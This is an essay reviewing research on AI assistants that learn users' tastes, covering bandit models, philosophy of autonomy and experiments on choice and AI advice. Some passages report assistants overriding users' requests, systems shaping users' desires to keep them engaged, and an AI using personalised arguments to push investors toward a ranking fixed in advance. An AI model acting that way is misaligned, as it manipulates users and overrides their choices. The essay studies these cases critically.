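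Chan and colleagues also give a general limit on how well an assistant can identify the best restaurant from her requests. For it to err with probability at most *f* among *N* restaurants, the requests must carry at least (1 − *f*) log₂ *N* − 1 bits of information about which is best. With 16 restaurants and a 10% error rate, they must carry at least 2.6 of the 4 bits needed to specify one restaurant. An assistant may find it harder to help someone who chooses well but unpredictably than someone who chooses badly in a way it can interpret.

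The test used simulated users with four options and 50 rounds, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows the change in total reward when the assistant knew how the user learned, and when it wrongly assumed that the user already knew the best option and only occasionally chose another by mistake.

| How the simulated user chose | Assistant knew how she learned | Assistant assumed she already knew |
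|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Best so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The wrong assumption did harm in four out of five cases. With help from an assistant that correctly modelled how they learn, win-stay, lose-shift users cut their regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. A designer won't know how a real user learns, but an assistant built for the first kind of user in the table also helped the next three.

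The three-stage pattern of exploring, observing and exploiting appeared most clearly in a version where the assistant could either choose for the user or let her choose. It had to let her choose in the middle stage, because it could learn her opinion only by watching her choices. Assistants that assumed she already knew what she liked skipped the exploring stage.

### What requests cannot reveal

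Suppose Ruth eats Thai food every night. She may dislike everything else, or she may like six other cuisines just as much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this case to prove a limit on what an observer can infer. If the observer knows only that a learner's average regret falls to zero, it can find her best option but can't in general find how much she likes the others. An assistant with only this knowledge could book Ruth's usual Thai dinner, but might not know what she would like instead if the restaurant closed.

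The observer can learn more if her choices vary in a regular way. Suppose she picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. If she ends up eating Thai three times as often as Romanian, the difference in value is (ln 3)/β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates of this kind improve as her own estimates do, if the observer knows β. Her visits to second-best restaurants are therefore useful data, which an assistant stops collecting if it always books her favourite.

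When a user is slow to learn what she likes, the system learns slowly too. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, modelled a system that offers two items at a time and observes only which one the user takes. Over *T* choices, their method's regret (its total shortfall compared with always offering the best item) grows at most roughly as *T* to the power ½ + γ, where γ runs from 0 for a good learner towards ½ for a very poor one. With a hundred times as many choices, this bound grows tenfold at γ = 0 and about 32-fold at γ = 0.25. They also describe a vicious circle in which a small early bias in the recommendations distorts what the user learns, and she may then keep refusing the item that would suit her best.

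Ruth may also misjudge her own experiences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who misperceives outcomes. Suppose a restaurant is good on 60% of evenings, and Ruth recognizes every good meal but mistakes half the bad ones for good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant that is good on 80% of evenings, and an assistant cannot tell the two apart from her choices, however many it records. If her bias instead grows with her confidence, as in confirmation bias, an assistant could detect it by arranging a run of bad meals and checking whether she keeps coming back, though few diners would welcome that. With food, she may not be making a mistake, since a meal she experiences as good is arguably a good meal for her. The result is more worrying for something like a sleep remedy, where she can be wrong about whether it works.

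### Experiments with people

Chan and colleagues tested their assistant only on simulated users. The companion experiment with real people is Pandya and colleagues' slot-machine game. Its programs could see the payoffs, unlike Chan and colleagues' assistant, but they couldn't override anyone.

Over 30 plays, people alone had an average regret of 23 points. The standard upper confidence bound program, playing alone, also had 23, and the version that explores less as the game nears its end had 22. A program that nearly always picked the machine that had done best so far had 36, and one that picked at random 90% of the time had 40.

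Only the program that took the number of remaining plays into account improved people's results. People who got its suggestions scored about six points more on average than people who got the standard program's, although the two programs differed by only one point when they played alone. The mostly greedy program scored 13 points less than the standard one when it played alone, but people did about equally well with either. So a designer can't choose an assistant by testing how well it does without the user.

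The best program's suggestions also had the largest delayed effect. Without help, people took an average of 5.4 plays to reach the machine the program would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions.

The researchers also sorted the players by how they explored when alone. Of the 21 who tried nearly everything and then settled down, 57% got their highest score with the program that did the same, compared with 16% of the 31 who kept exploring throughout. The mostly greedy program was best for 39% of those 31. The players who settled down cut their regret to 16 with the program that matched them, well below that program's regret when it played alone. This suggests that an assistant should adapt to how Ruth explores as well as to what she likes. But the researchers sorted people by hand after seeing their choices, and the 31 had about the same average regret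 with either program. The players also weren't discovering a taste, because the machines gave points and everyone already knew that more points were better.

### What the model leaves out

In the assistive bandit, the assistant can send Ruth to the Romanian restaurant when she asks for Thai. Real assistants can seldom do this, and she would probably delete one that did. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) study a user who can refuse recommendations. She rejects an option only when her experience shows that another is clearly better, and the system can't observe how much she enjoys the options she accepts. It can still find her best option, but to be wrong with probability at most δ it needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations, compared with log(1/δ) if it could observe her enjoyment. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore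 takes about ten times as many recommendations instead of twice as many.

Overriding also assumes that the assistant knows better. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated an assistant that corrected for a user's excessive caution. When the risky option was better, the correction raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the safe option was better, it lowered her return from 161.4 to 159.2, because her caution had been helping her.

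The model also assigns no value to Ruth choosing for herself. A Romanian dinner that she picked and the same dinner booked against her wishes get the same score. That is accurate if she doesn't mind being overruled. But suppose she enjoys the dinner 0.1 less each time the assistant overrules her. Overruling her on 25 evenings out of 50 would then reduce her total enjoyment by 2.5, which is more than the 2.13 the assistant gained for the first user in the simulations.

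## Asking whether finding out for oneself has value of its own

Suppose the assistant never made a mistake. It tells Ruth that she would dislike the Romanian place, and she knows it is right. Dinner there now has no value of information, since it couldn't change where she eats afterwards. If she still loses something by not going, it must be something other than knowing whether she would like the place.

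Philosophers have suggested several reasons why finding out for oneself might have value of its own, most of them without software in mind. Their arguments are much stronger for choosing a career than for choosing a soup, and some fail if the prediction is perfect.

### Mill on following good advice

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave three reasons not to follow custom blindly. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Their conclusions, even if correct, may not suit a person with an unusual character or unusual circumstances. And a person who follows a custom merely because it is the custom doesn't develop his own judgement, even if the custom is good and suits him.

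A perfect personal prediction removes the first two reasons, because it is right and it is about Ruth. Mill might have welcomed it. He observed that a man can't get boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he doubted that a life was any easier to fit. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, similarly compares training a language model on everyone's averaged preferences to designing a single shoe size for all humans. If 60% of the people who rate its answers want directness and 40% want caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the 40% badly. Gârbacea argues that tailoring a model to each user's preferences respects people's autonomy better. That is a good reason for Ruth to prefer a personal prediction to a general one, but it doesn't settle whether she should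 find out for herself.

Mill's third reason applies even when the advice is perfect. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People exercise their powers of perception, judgement and feeling only when they make a choice.
2. Like muscles, these powers improve only with use.
3. A person who does something merely because others do it makes no choice.
4. Having well-developed powers is part of living well, and not only a way to get good results.
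5. So a person who always follows guidance loses something, even if the guidance is always right.

Mill granted that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using any of these powers, but asked what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers, and thought exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss.

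The third premise is doubtful when Ruth uses an assistant. If she has looked at its record and decided to trust it about soup, she has made a choice, and Mill himself preferred following custom intelligently to following it mechanically. The first premise seems too strong as well, because she also uses her judgement when she eats the soup, whoever picked it. People will disagree most about the fourth. Someone who thinks a life goes well if it is enjoyable has no reason to accept it, and Mill's question about a person's worth won't persuade them. Still, many parents would be uneasy if their grown-up daughter had a pleasant life in which she had never decided anything.

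Mill added that a person needs and exercises these powers in proportion to how much of her conduct she decides for herself. So on his view Ruth loses almost nothing by delegating one dinner, but she would lose a good deal by delegating all her dinners, her reading, her friendships and her job.

### Practice at judging

A more practical argument doesn't need the fourth premise. By trying things, Ruth gets better at noticing how she responds, at telling a cuisine she dislikes from a badly cooked meal, and at changing her mind. She needs these skills whenever the assistant is unavailable or wrong. Each shortcut takes away a little practice, so after many shortcuts she may be worse at choosing for herself, even if they were all correct.

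If the assistant were perfect and always available, Ruth would never need the skill, and the only reason left to develop it would be Mill's claim that it is worth having anyway. The argument for developing it is much stronger with real assistants, because they make mistakes and Ruth needs the same skill to notice a bad recommendation.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) collects evidence that people lose skills in this way at work. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the tasks without it. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Students who had used an AI tool to comment on each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once they no longer had it.

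The student result is the weakest of these, since people may do worse without a useful tool even if using it hasn't weakened their skills. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be deskilling. None of these results concerns taste. The film enthusiasts who predicted better than the software on MovieLens had had plenty of practice, which fits the argument, but people who know their own taste well may also be more likely to become enthusiasts.

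The obvious reply is that time saved on one discovery can go to another. Suppose it would take Ruth nine evenings to find a choir she likes. A perfect assistant names it at once, which saves her eight evenings. If she spends them learning to sing or trying pottery, she may end up with more practice at judging. This seems right, but it depends on how she uses the evenings. If the assistant also picks the hobby, the teacher and the first three songs, she has little left to practise judging.

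### Mill's life as an experiment

Mill thought that people should test the worth of different ways of living in practice, and he called these tests "experiments of living". *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's 1991 argument that Mill's own life was the model for them. Mill's father brought him up on the theories of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised that he wouldn't. *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, a volume of his collected works, quotes his description of himself as having "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail". Bentham's theory offered him no remedy, and Anderson treats the crisis as evidence against the theory.

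Her account suggests an argument against relying on even a perfect prediction:

1. The crucial test of an idea of the good life is whether it is compelling to the person who lives by it and helps her explain and resolve her own crises.
2. She can't complete that test without living by the idea.
3. A prediction of what she will like doesn't show her whether she is right to care about those things.
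4. So predictions can't replace every experiment in living.

The second premise is only partly true. A perfect assistant could have warned the fifteen-year-old Mill that he would stop caring about his goals, and the warning might have spared him a miserable winter. People who read about his crisis can learn from it without having one. But the young Mill would have had to take the failure of Bentham's theory on trust, and he might not have understood what to put in its place. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for ideas about how to live. It is less convincing for Ruth's choice of restaurant, which hardly tests any such idea unless she is thinking of becoming a vegetarian.

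As Schliesser notes, Mill's father carried out the experiment on him, so Mill didn't choose it. If Anderson is right about its value, a person can learn something important firsthand from a trial that someone else arranged. An assistant could therefore propose the trials and leave Ruth to work out what they mean.

Ryan Muldoon, another philosopher whom Schliesser discusses, reads experiments in living as a way for whole societies to discover better arrangements and learn why existing ones work. On that reading, when Ruth skips a trial, other people may lose what they would have learned from it. Schliesser compares this with New Lanark, the mill village that Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and schooled his workers, drilled them in his principles from a very early age, and regarded the village as an experiment to test those principles. The village was immensely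 profitable, but Owen wanted orderly and productive workers and had little interest in whether they discovered anything about themselves. A company follows Owen's example rather than Mill's if it learns a lot from its customers' trials while they learn nothing.

### Being the author of one's life

Mill also held that, for anyone with reasonable common sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is best simply because it is theirs. Joseph Raz developed a related idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Applied to assistants, his idea gives this argument:

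1. A life goes better if the person living it has shaped it through her own choices.
2. If an assistant makes those choices, she has shaped less of her life.
3. So her life is worse in that respect, even if every choice suits her perfectly.

This objection applies to delegating a choice, but a person can hear a prediction without delegating anything. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that she would be miserable as a lawyer and content as a carpenter. She can still choose law, perhaps because her town badly needs a lawyer, and she would choose with better information than most law students have. She gives up some authorship only if the assistant enrols her on a carpentry course or she starts treating its forecasts as instructions.

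Even then, she may have freely chosen to delegate. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy as having the abilities needed to govern oneself and acting on one's own values. They accept that people can sensibly give up autonomy in one task to gain more of it overall. For example, a programmer may lose some ability to write code unaided but produce better code with an AI tool. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing a skill such as mental arithmetic.

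*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) applies Harry Frankfurt's work to AI assistants. That work offers one way to tell whether a choice Ruth delegates is still her own. Frankfurt contrasted two addicts who both give in to their craving. One is glad to have the craving and the other wishes he didn't, and only the first fully owns what he does. By the same test, if Ruth wants the assistant to choose her dinner and is content with wanting that, the choice is hers.

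The test is less reliable if the assistant has influenced what she is content with. Someone who has never picked her own music may be happy to let software do it, but she has little basis for comparison. Freely chosen delegation seems a good answer to the authorship argument when the person has some experience of choosing for herself and can easily take the decision back. Schiller and colleagues also question whether people will take responsibility for a plan that an assistant made, rather than blame the assistant when the plan goes wrong.

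### When software reaches a desire first

So far the assistant has predicted a taste that Ruth either has or would have. Schiller and colleagues are concerned with what they call interception, in which a system predicts what people want early enough to affect what they come to want. This could take two forms. An assistant might keep catering to a person's existing preferences because stable preferences are easier to predict, which would make it harder for her to realise that she wants something different. Or it might take advantage of her changeability by trying new ways to arouse her desires so that she keeps using it. They expect that commercial incentives may favour a mix of the two.

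Their paper is a philosophical analysis, and they say that research on the subject is still limited. But it shows a problem with the idea of a perfect prediction. Suppose Ruth would come to love whichever she heard more of this year, jazz or folk. The assistant could predict jazz, play her jazz, and be right, but it would also have been right if it had predicted folk and played her folk. A designer who measures only accuracy can't determine which the assistant should have chosen, and will always rate an assistant highly if it makes its own predictions come true.

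Schiller and colleagues ask whether an assistant should preserve people's preferences or encourage legitimate changes to them, and what would make a change legitimate, but they don't answer these questions. Gârbacea, who favours personalisation, also lists manipulation and locking in people's values among its risks, but thinks designers can manage them by limiting how far a model adapts.

A sceptic will say that nobody forms their tastes alone. Ruth may love sauerkraut because her grandmother made it, and she found most of her favourite books through friends and critics. Schiller and colleagues agree, holding that people become who they are through relationships with parents, friends, teachers and others. So neither they nor anyone else who accepts this point can object to outside influence as such.

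They do think an assistant differs from a friend, because it responds from within the user's point of view rather than from its own. When a friend takes Ruth to a folk concert, Ruth can see what her friend likes about it, argue with her on the way home, and allow for her friend's bias towards banjo music. An assistant that mirrors Ruth gives her no comparable view to question. An assistant can also produce and refine personal appeals without the human labour that limits an advertising agency.

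The difference in point of view seems less important to me, since plenty of friends also just echo what we think. The aim of the influence, and whether Ruth can see it, should matter more. A parent who hides the biscuits is trying to do a child good, while a system built to maximise viewing time will encourage whatever taste keeps Ruth watching. Designers can change that aim, so this objection applies to particular products rather than to every assistant. Schiller and colleagues also report that some users feel safer exploring sexual fantasies with a companion chatbot than with another person. For them, the software may make it easier to discover a desire.

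### Whether taste requires acquaintance

Philosophers of art have a more specific reason to think that a prediction can't do the work of an experience. Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle holds that a person must base judgements of aesthetic value on her own experience of the object. If a jazz expert tells Ruth that a recording is brilliantly complex, she may believe that the expert thinks so, but it would be odd for her to announce, without having heard it, that the recording is brilliantly complex. People have no such difficulty with a doctor's opinion about pills. The argument against a shortcut would be:

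1. A person may judge a thing's aesthetic value only from her own experience of it.
2. A prediction, however accurate, isn't an experience of the thing.
3. So a prediction can't entitle her to the judgement.

Philosophers who accept the principle disagree about why it holds, and others doubt it, as Nguyen describes in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*. Robert Hopkins defends "pessimism", the view that people can't properly form aesthetic beliefs from what others tell them. Jon Robson thinks the principle restricts what people may assert rather than what they may believe. The principle also rules out a person's own predictions. Someone who has enjoyed the rich textures of fifty abstract expressionist paintings still shouldn't declare that a Rothko she hasn't seen is richly textured.

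Even if the argument is sound, it gives Ruth little reason to refuse a shortcut, because it restricts what she may say about a film she hasn't seen, not how she decides which film to see. Aaron Meskin suggests that people learn from a recommendation only how likely they are to reach a certain judgement themselves, and Ruth can act on that without judging anything. If the assistant says she would find a film dull, she can skip it without going against the argument, as long as she doesn't tell people it's dull.

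### Taking a taxi to the finish line

Nguyen thinks that acquaintance is only part of what people want from art. He imagines Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio tour. Brandon looks at every painting it mentions, finds every detail, and accepts its verdict only after seeing for himself the qualities it describes. He never looks at anything else or forms an opinion without a guide. He has all the first-hand experience that Wollheim's acquaintance principle requires, but he seems to be missing something. Kate thinks hard about every film she sees, but calls a new one boring without having watched it. She breaks the principle, yet Nguyen thinks her life with art is going much better than Brandon's.

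His explanation is that appreciating art resembles playing a game. Marathon runners aim at the finish line, but a runner who took a taxi there would miss the point, because she wanted to run. Nguyen and his wife both try to win at board games, yet neither studies strategy guides in private, since their games would be less fun if one of them always won. In games like these, people adopt a goal for the sake of the activity of pursuing it. His argument about art is similar:

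1. When people appreciate art, they aim at correct judgements, but the main value lies in the activity of working them out.
2. A person who takes over someone else's judgement skips that activity.
3. So she misses most of the value, even if the judgement is correct.

Unlike the argument from skill, this argument is just as strong when the prediction is perfect, in the same way that a faster taxi is no more use to a marathon runner. Nguyen's later paper *Art as a Shelter from Science* draws a sharper contrast between science, which people do to get the right answers, and art, which they appreciate for the activity of perceiving particular things.

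Nguyen also describes how his own taste in food changed. He used to live happily on TV dinners and fast food, but after a trip with a friend who knew more about food, the burgers and fish sticks in his small town no longer appealed to him. He enjoyed fewer meals after that, but believes his life with food had improved. A designer who scored an assistant by total enjoyment, as in the bandit models, would count the trip as a failure, and readers may agree. The story also suggests that guidance can develop a taste, because Nguyen credits the friend with exposing him to better food.

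His theory leaves plenty of room for assistants to make recommendations. Critics and other experts are good at finding works that repay attention, so he is happy to let them suggest what to watch, as long as people then make up their own minds. He contrasts two responses to an argument about the film *Paprika*. One is to settle it by pointing out that 83% of critics liked the film, and the other is to read good critics and watch it again. An assistant could likewise tell Ruth that a film will reward two hours of her attention without telling her what to think of it. It would be harder to defend an assistant that summarised the film and told her what her opinion would have been.

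Riggle, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, doubts the first two premises. If a friend persuades Ruth that an album is wonderful, she has a reason to listen to it, so borrowing a judgement may start the activity instead of ending it. Riggle also argues that people value their aesthetic beliefs as well as the process of reaching them. Someone who woke up without her love of Impressionist painting would feel that she had lost part of herself. Riggle describes aesthetic life as a social practice in which people share what they love and help each other develop their individual tastes.

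The first objection seems correct about recommendations, but Nguyen can accept most of it, since he objects chiefly to borrowing that ends people's engagement. The second is more damaging because it gives the result of a discovery a value of its own. But it doesn't make the shortcut look much better. If Ruth's tastes matter to her partly because she formed them, a list of correct predictions about what she would love doesn't replace them. Riggle's emphasis on other people also suggests a loss that neither premise mentions. If the assistant always knows which album Ruth will love, her friends have less reason to play her their own favorites.

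### From printer paper to partners

Struggle has no value when the outcome is all that matters. Nguyen accepts this too. He takes whatever pills his doctor prescribes because he wants the right answer in medicine and has good reason to trust her. If a perfect assistant tells Ruth which printer paper won't jam, she loses nothing of value. Testing six brands herself would only make her better at buying printer paper, and the choice doesn't shape her life.

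It helps to ask Ruth whether she would be glad to have the answer immediately, with no effort. She obviously would for printer paper but probably wouldn't for a detective novel, although Nguyen notes that some readers turn to the last page because they want the story and don't care about the puzzle. People also differ about food: Ruth may enjoy exploring an unfamiliar menu, while her neighbour just wants to eat by seven. An assistant can't tell from the type of product alone whether someone wants to find out for themselves, so it should ask.

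The case for finding out for oneself is clearest in art, but it applies mainly to forming a judgement. Choosing what to watch is often a chore, and Ruth can hand over much of it and still form her own judgements, which is what Nguyen cares about. She might still do some of the choosing herself if, for example, she likes browsing in record shops.

Work is more complicated because the outcome also matters a great deal. Nobody should spend three years in law school for the experience of discovering that they hate law if they could have learned this from a reliable prediction. But a job takes up much of a person's life and may change what she values, and the arguments from authorship and experiments in living both apply to it. Ruth could reasonably use predictions to rule out jobs she would hate, then try some of the others before committing to one. How satisfied people are when they choose for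 themselves is a separate, empirical question.

Getting to know someone is a large part of being close to them, so a prediction can't replace it in friendship or love. If a perfect assistant told Ruth that she and Daniel would be happy together in two years, it would be sensible for her to meet him, but they would still have to spend those two years getting to know each other.

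## Checking how choosing or delegating affects satisfaction

Suppose Ruth and her neighbour eat the same stuffed cabbage at the same table. Ruth picked the restaurant, and an assistant picked it for him. If choosing makes people happier with what they get, she should enjoy her dinner more than he does. Experiments can test this without settling whether Mill was right that choosing is part of living well.

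Psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory predicts that she will. According to the theory, people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. When a situation meets those needs, people are more intrinsically motivated, meaning they do the activity for its own sake. Offering a choice is the most obvious way to support autonomy, so people who choose an activity should enjoy it more and keep at it longer than people who have no say. Pressure should reduce both enjoyment and persistence.

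### Forty-one studies of choice

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies from 1974 to 2004. In a typical study, some people chose which puzzles to work on and others were assigned theirs. The experimenters then left everyone alone and timed how long they carried on. Choosers were more motivated by 0.30 or 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. At 0.30, the average chooser scores higher than about 62% of non-choosers. The estimate fell to about 0.22 after a correction for studies that seemed to be missing.

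The effect was much larger in some conditions than in others.

| Condition | Effect of choice on motivation |
|---|---|
| Choosing between activities | 0.16 |
| Choosing details that don't affect the task | 0.59 |
| One choice | 0.21 |
| Two to four choices | 0.61 |
| Five or more choices | 0.32 |
| No reward | 0.35 |
| Separate reward for doing the task | −0.01 |
| Adults | 0.25 |
| Children | 0.55 |

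The advantage of choosing trivial details over choosing whole activities is surprising, but it was statistically significant under only one of the two models. If it is real, an assistant could choose Ruth's restaurant and still leave her much of the pleasure of choosing by letting her pick the table and the wine.

Two of the studies resembled what an assistant does. Wheeler (1992) and Dwyer (1995) asked some people in aerobics classes to rate pieces of music, and told them the music in class would reflect the group's preferences. Other people heard the same music without having rated anything. Those who thought their tastes had counted enjoyed the class more, by 0.44 standard deviations in Wheeler's study and 0.98 in Dwyer's. Ruth might likewise enjoy a dinner more because the assistant tells her it used her preferences, whether or not it did.

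These results are mostly about motivation. Only one of the 41 studies measured satisfaction with the task, and its estimate of 0.08 was too imprecise to show whether choice helped or hurt. Choice had no reliable effect on how much people learned. But a later classroom experiment by Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010), reported in *The effectiveness and relative importance of choice in the classroom*, found that students enjoyed homework more and scored higher on the unit test when they could choose between two assignments on the same content.

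Other experiments found drawbacks to choosing. Flowerday and Schraw (2003) found that students who chose between an essay and a crossword put in less effort than students given no choice, and that students who set their own pace studied for less time and did worse. Roy Baumeister and colleagues argued that every choice uses up a limited store of self-control, but large replications have since found little evidence of one. Moller, Deci and Ryan (2006) found that choosing tired people only when the experimenter subtly pushed them towards one option. An assistant that offers Ruth three restaurants while plainly urging one of them may therefore give her the work of choosing without the benefit.

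### When a mother chooses

Nearly all of these studies compared choosing for oneself with having a stranger choose. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) also tested having someone the participants trusted choose for them. The participants were children seven to nine years old, according to Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, and were either Asian American or Anglo American. They solved anagrams with markers in San Francisco's Japantown, according to Ethan Zuckerman's notes from a talk by Iyengar. Some children chose their own anagrams and markers, some had the experimenter choose, and some were told that their mothers had chosen.

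The table shows how much longer, in standard deviations, the children who had chosen for themselves kept playing with anagrams in their free time. A negative number means they stopped sooner.

| Compared with children for whom | Anglo American | Asian American |
|---|---|---|
| the experimenter chose | +2.58 | +1.15 |
| their mother chose | +2.74 | −1.06 |

Both groups disliked having a stranger choose. But the Asian American children played longest and did best on the anagrams when they thought their mothers had chosen. A second experiment, in which peers chose, had similar results.

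The numbers are suspiciously large, so the direction of the cultural difference is more believable than its size. Each group had only 17 or 18 children, and Patall and colleagues treated two of the effects from these experiments as outliers and cut them to 1.56 before averaging. D'Ailly (2004) found that choice raised interest by only 0.19 among 130 children.

In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar suggest that a difference in how people see their own actions may explain this. People in cultures that stress independence feel that they act as individuals, while people in cultures that stress interdependence feel more that they act as part of a group. A child from an interdependent culture may therefore experience her mother's choice as partly her own. This fits self-determination theory better than it first appears, because the theory is about whether people feel controlled, and a choice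 made by someone close may not feel like control.

Culture may also affect what an assistant can learn from past choices. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, ran six studies with middle-class Indians and North Americans and found that the North Americans' choices followed their personal preferences more closely. If Ruth orders what her family expects, her order history will be a poor guide to what she enjoys.

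### When every option is bad

Botti and Iyengar (2004), in *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*, compared people who chose an option with people who were given one. Choosers were more satisfied than the others with what they got when the options were pleasant, but less satisfied when the options were unpleasant. People still wanted to choose even when the options were unpleasant. So asking Ruth whether she would like to decide won't reliably show whether she'll be glad she did.

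For *Tragic Choices*, a study of a much graver case, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose critically ill newborns had died after life support was withdrawn. In the United States the parents had generally made the decision, and in France the doctors had. The American parents were more distressed by their part in it, but were reluctant to say that someone else should have decided. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the interviews alone can't show that choosing caused the extra distress, but the researchers found the same pattern when they gave people hypothetical versions of the decision.

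An older experiment seems to contradict this. Patall and colleagues cite Zimbardo and colleagues (1965), who found that people minded eating grasshoppers less when they felt they had chosen to do it. The difference may be that those people felt free to refuse, so they could tell themselves they had a good reason for eating one. Someone who must pick one of three bad options can't justify her choice that way and can only blame herself if she picks the wrong one.

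People seem to anticipate that blame. *Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2018) found that people are more willing to hand over a choice when it is difficult, partly to avoid regretting their own decision. Ruth might ask the assistant to choose between two bad flats even if she thinks it knows no more about flats than she does.

Having too many good options may also make choosing unpleasant. In Iyengar and Lepper's *When choice is demotivating* (2000), people with many options enjoyed deciding more, but also found it harder and more frustrating, and were less satisfied afterwards. Other researchers have often failed to reproduce the effect, so it is a weak reason for an assistant to hide most of the options.

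### Experiments with AI advisers

People say they want AI systems to leave the decision to them. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people about four designs for advice on health and money. Participants rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred a human expert to give both information and a recommendation, but an AI to give only information.

People often do what an AI recommends. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said so.

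Right after the conversation, people who received the advice felt slightly worse than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up the difference was gone. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies in the control group. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

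Personalised help can weaken people's feeling that a result is their own. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, had 46 people read two articles and write an essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. One group got suggestions based only on passages the writer had highlighted, while the other got suggestions based on the full articles.

| Measure | Suggestions from own highlights | Suggestions from full articles |
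|---|---|---|
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay that was unedited AI text | 92% | 71% |
| Edits | 588 | 1,847 |

Qin and colleagues think that people in the first group highlighted to feed the software rather than to understand what they read. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, though an experiment with 46 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. The personalisation was also unusual because it used the passages people marked rather than their tastes. Still, a designer who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the drop in ownership.

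Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a similar gap between what people did and how they rated the AI. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss the ranking with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what would suit the investor. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their job, age, income and values. With these personalized arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them.

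The tailored arguments had no detectable effect on how people rated the AI's correctness, intelligence or trustworthiness, or on whether they would use it again. People did notice that the AI had influenced them more. Those who knew less about investing felt more influenced than the experts and gained more confidence from the conversation. That is worrying for someone like Ruth, who would be using an assistant where she has little experience and could become more confident in a choice that the software had picked by rotation.

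A longer study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice over five days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a survey, and a third had neither. People in all three groups became more willing to take the model's advice over time. In a test of overreliance, personalisation didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions, although those whose model had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones. Personalisation also didn't detectably change how much people regretted what they had shared or decided during the study.

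That is mildly reassuring, but five days is too short for most decisions about relationships to go wrong. People who used the version with a memory or the version without personalisation were also less comfortable asking other people for advice after the study than before it. Those who used the survey version showed no such drop for friends and experts. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

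None of these experiments compared people who chose for themselves with people who had an AI choose for them. The evidence on delegation is about choices made by mothers, doctors and experimenters, and in the studies of AI, people got advice they were free to ignore.

### What to record instead of immediate satisfaction

Asking Ruth to rate each dinner as she leaves the restaurant would be an easy but misleading way to check whether she is better off delegating. Her rating combines how well the food suits her with how she feels about having chosen it, and that feeling may fade within weeks. The rating also doesn't account for any better restaurant that the assistant steered her away from.

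The team should ask about regret some weeks later and name a specific alternative, such as "Would you rather have gone to the Romanian place?" Low regret scores are hard to interpret, because people who delegate may not know what they missed. The team could therefore invite a random sample of users to try the rejected option before answering.

Repeat choice is harder to fake, since Ruth has to spend another evening and more money. It counts as evidence that she likes the restaurant only if she goes back without a prompt. If the assistant rebooks the restaurant and she doesn't cancel, the booking is weak evidence of what she wants.

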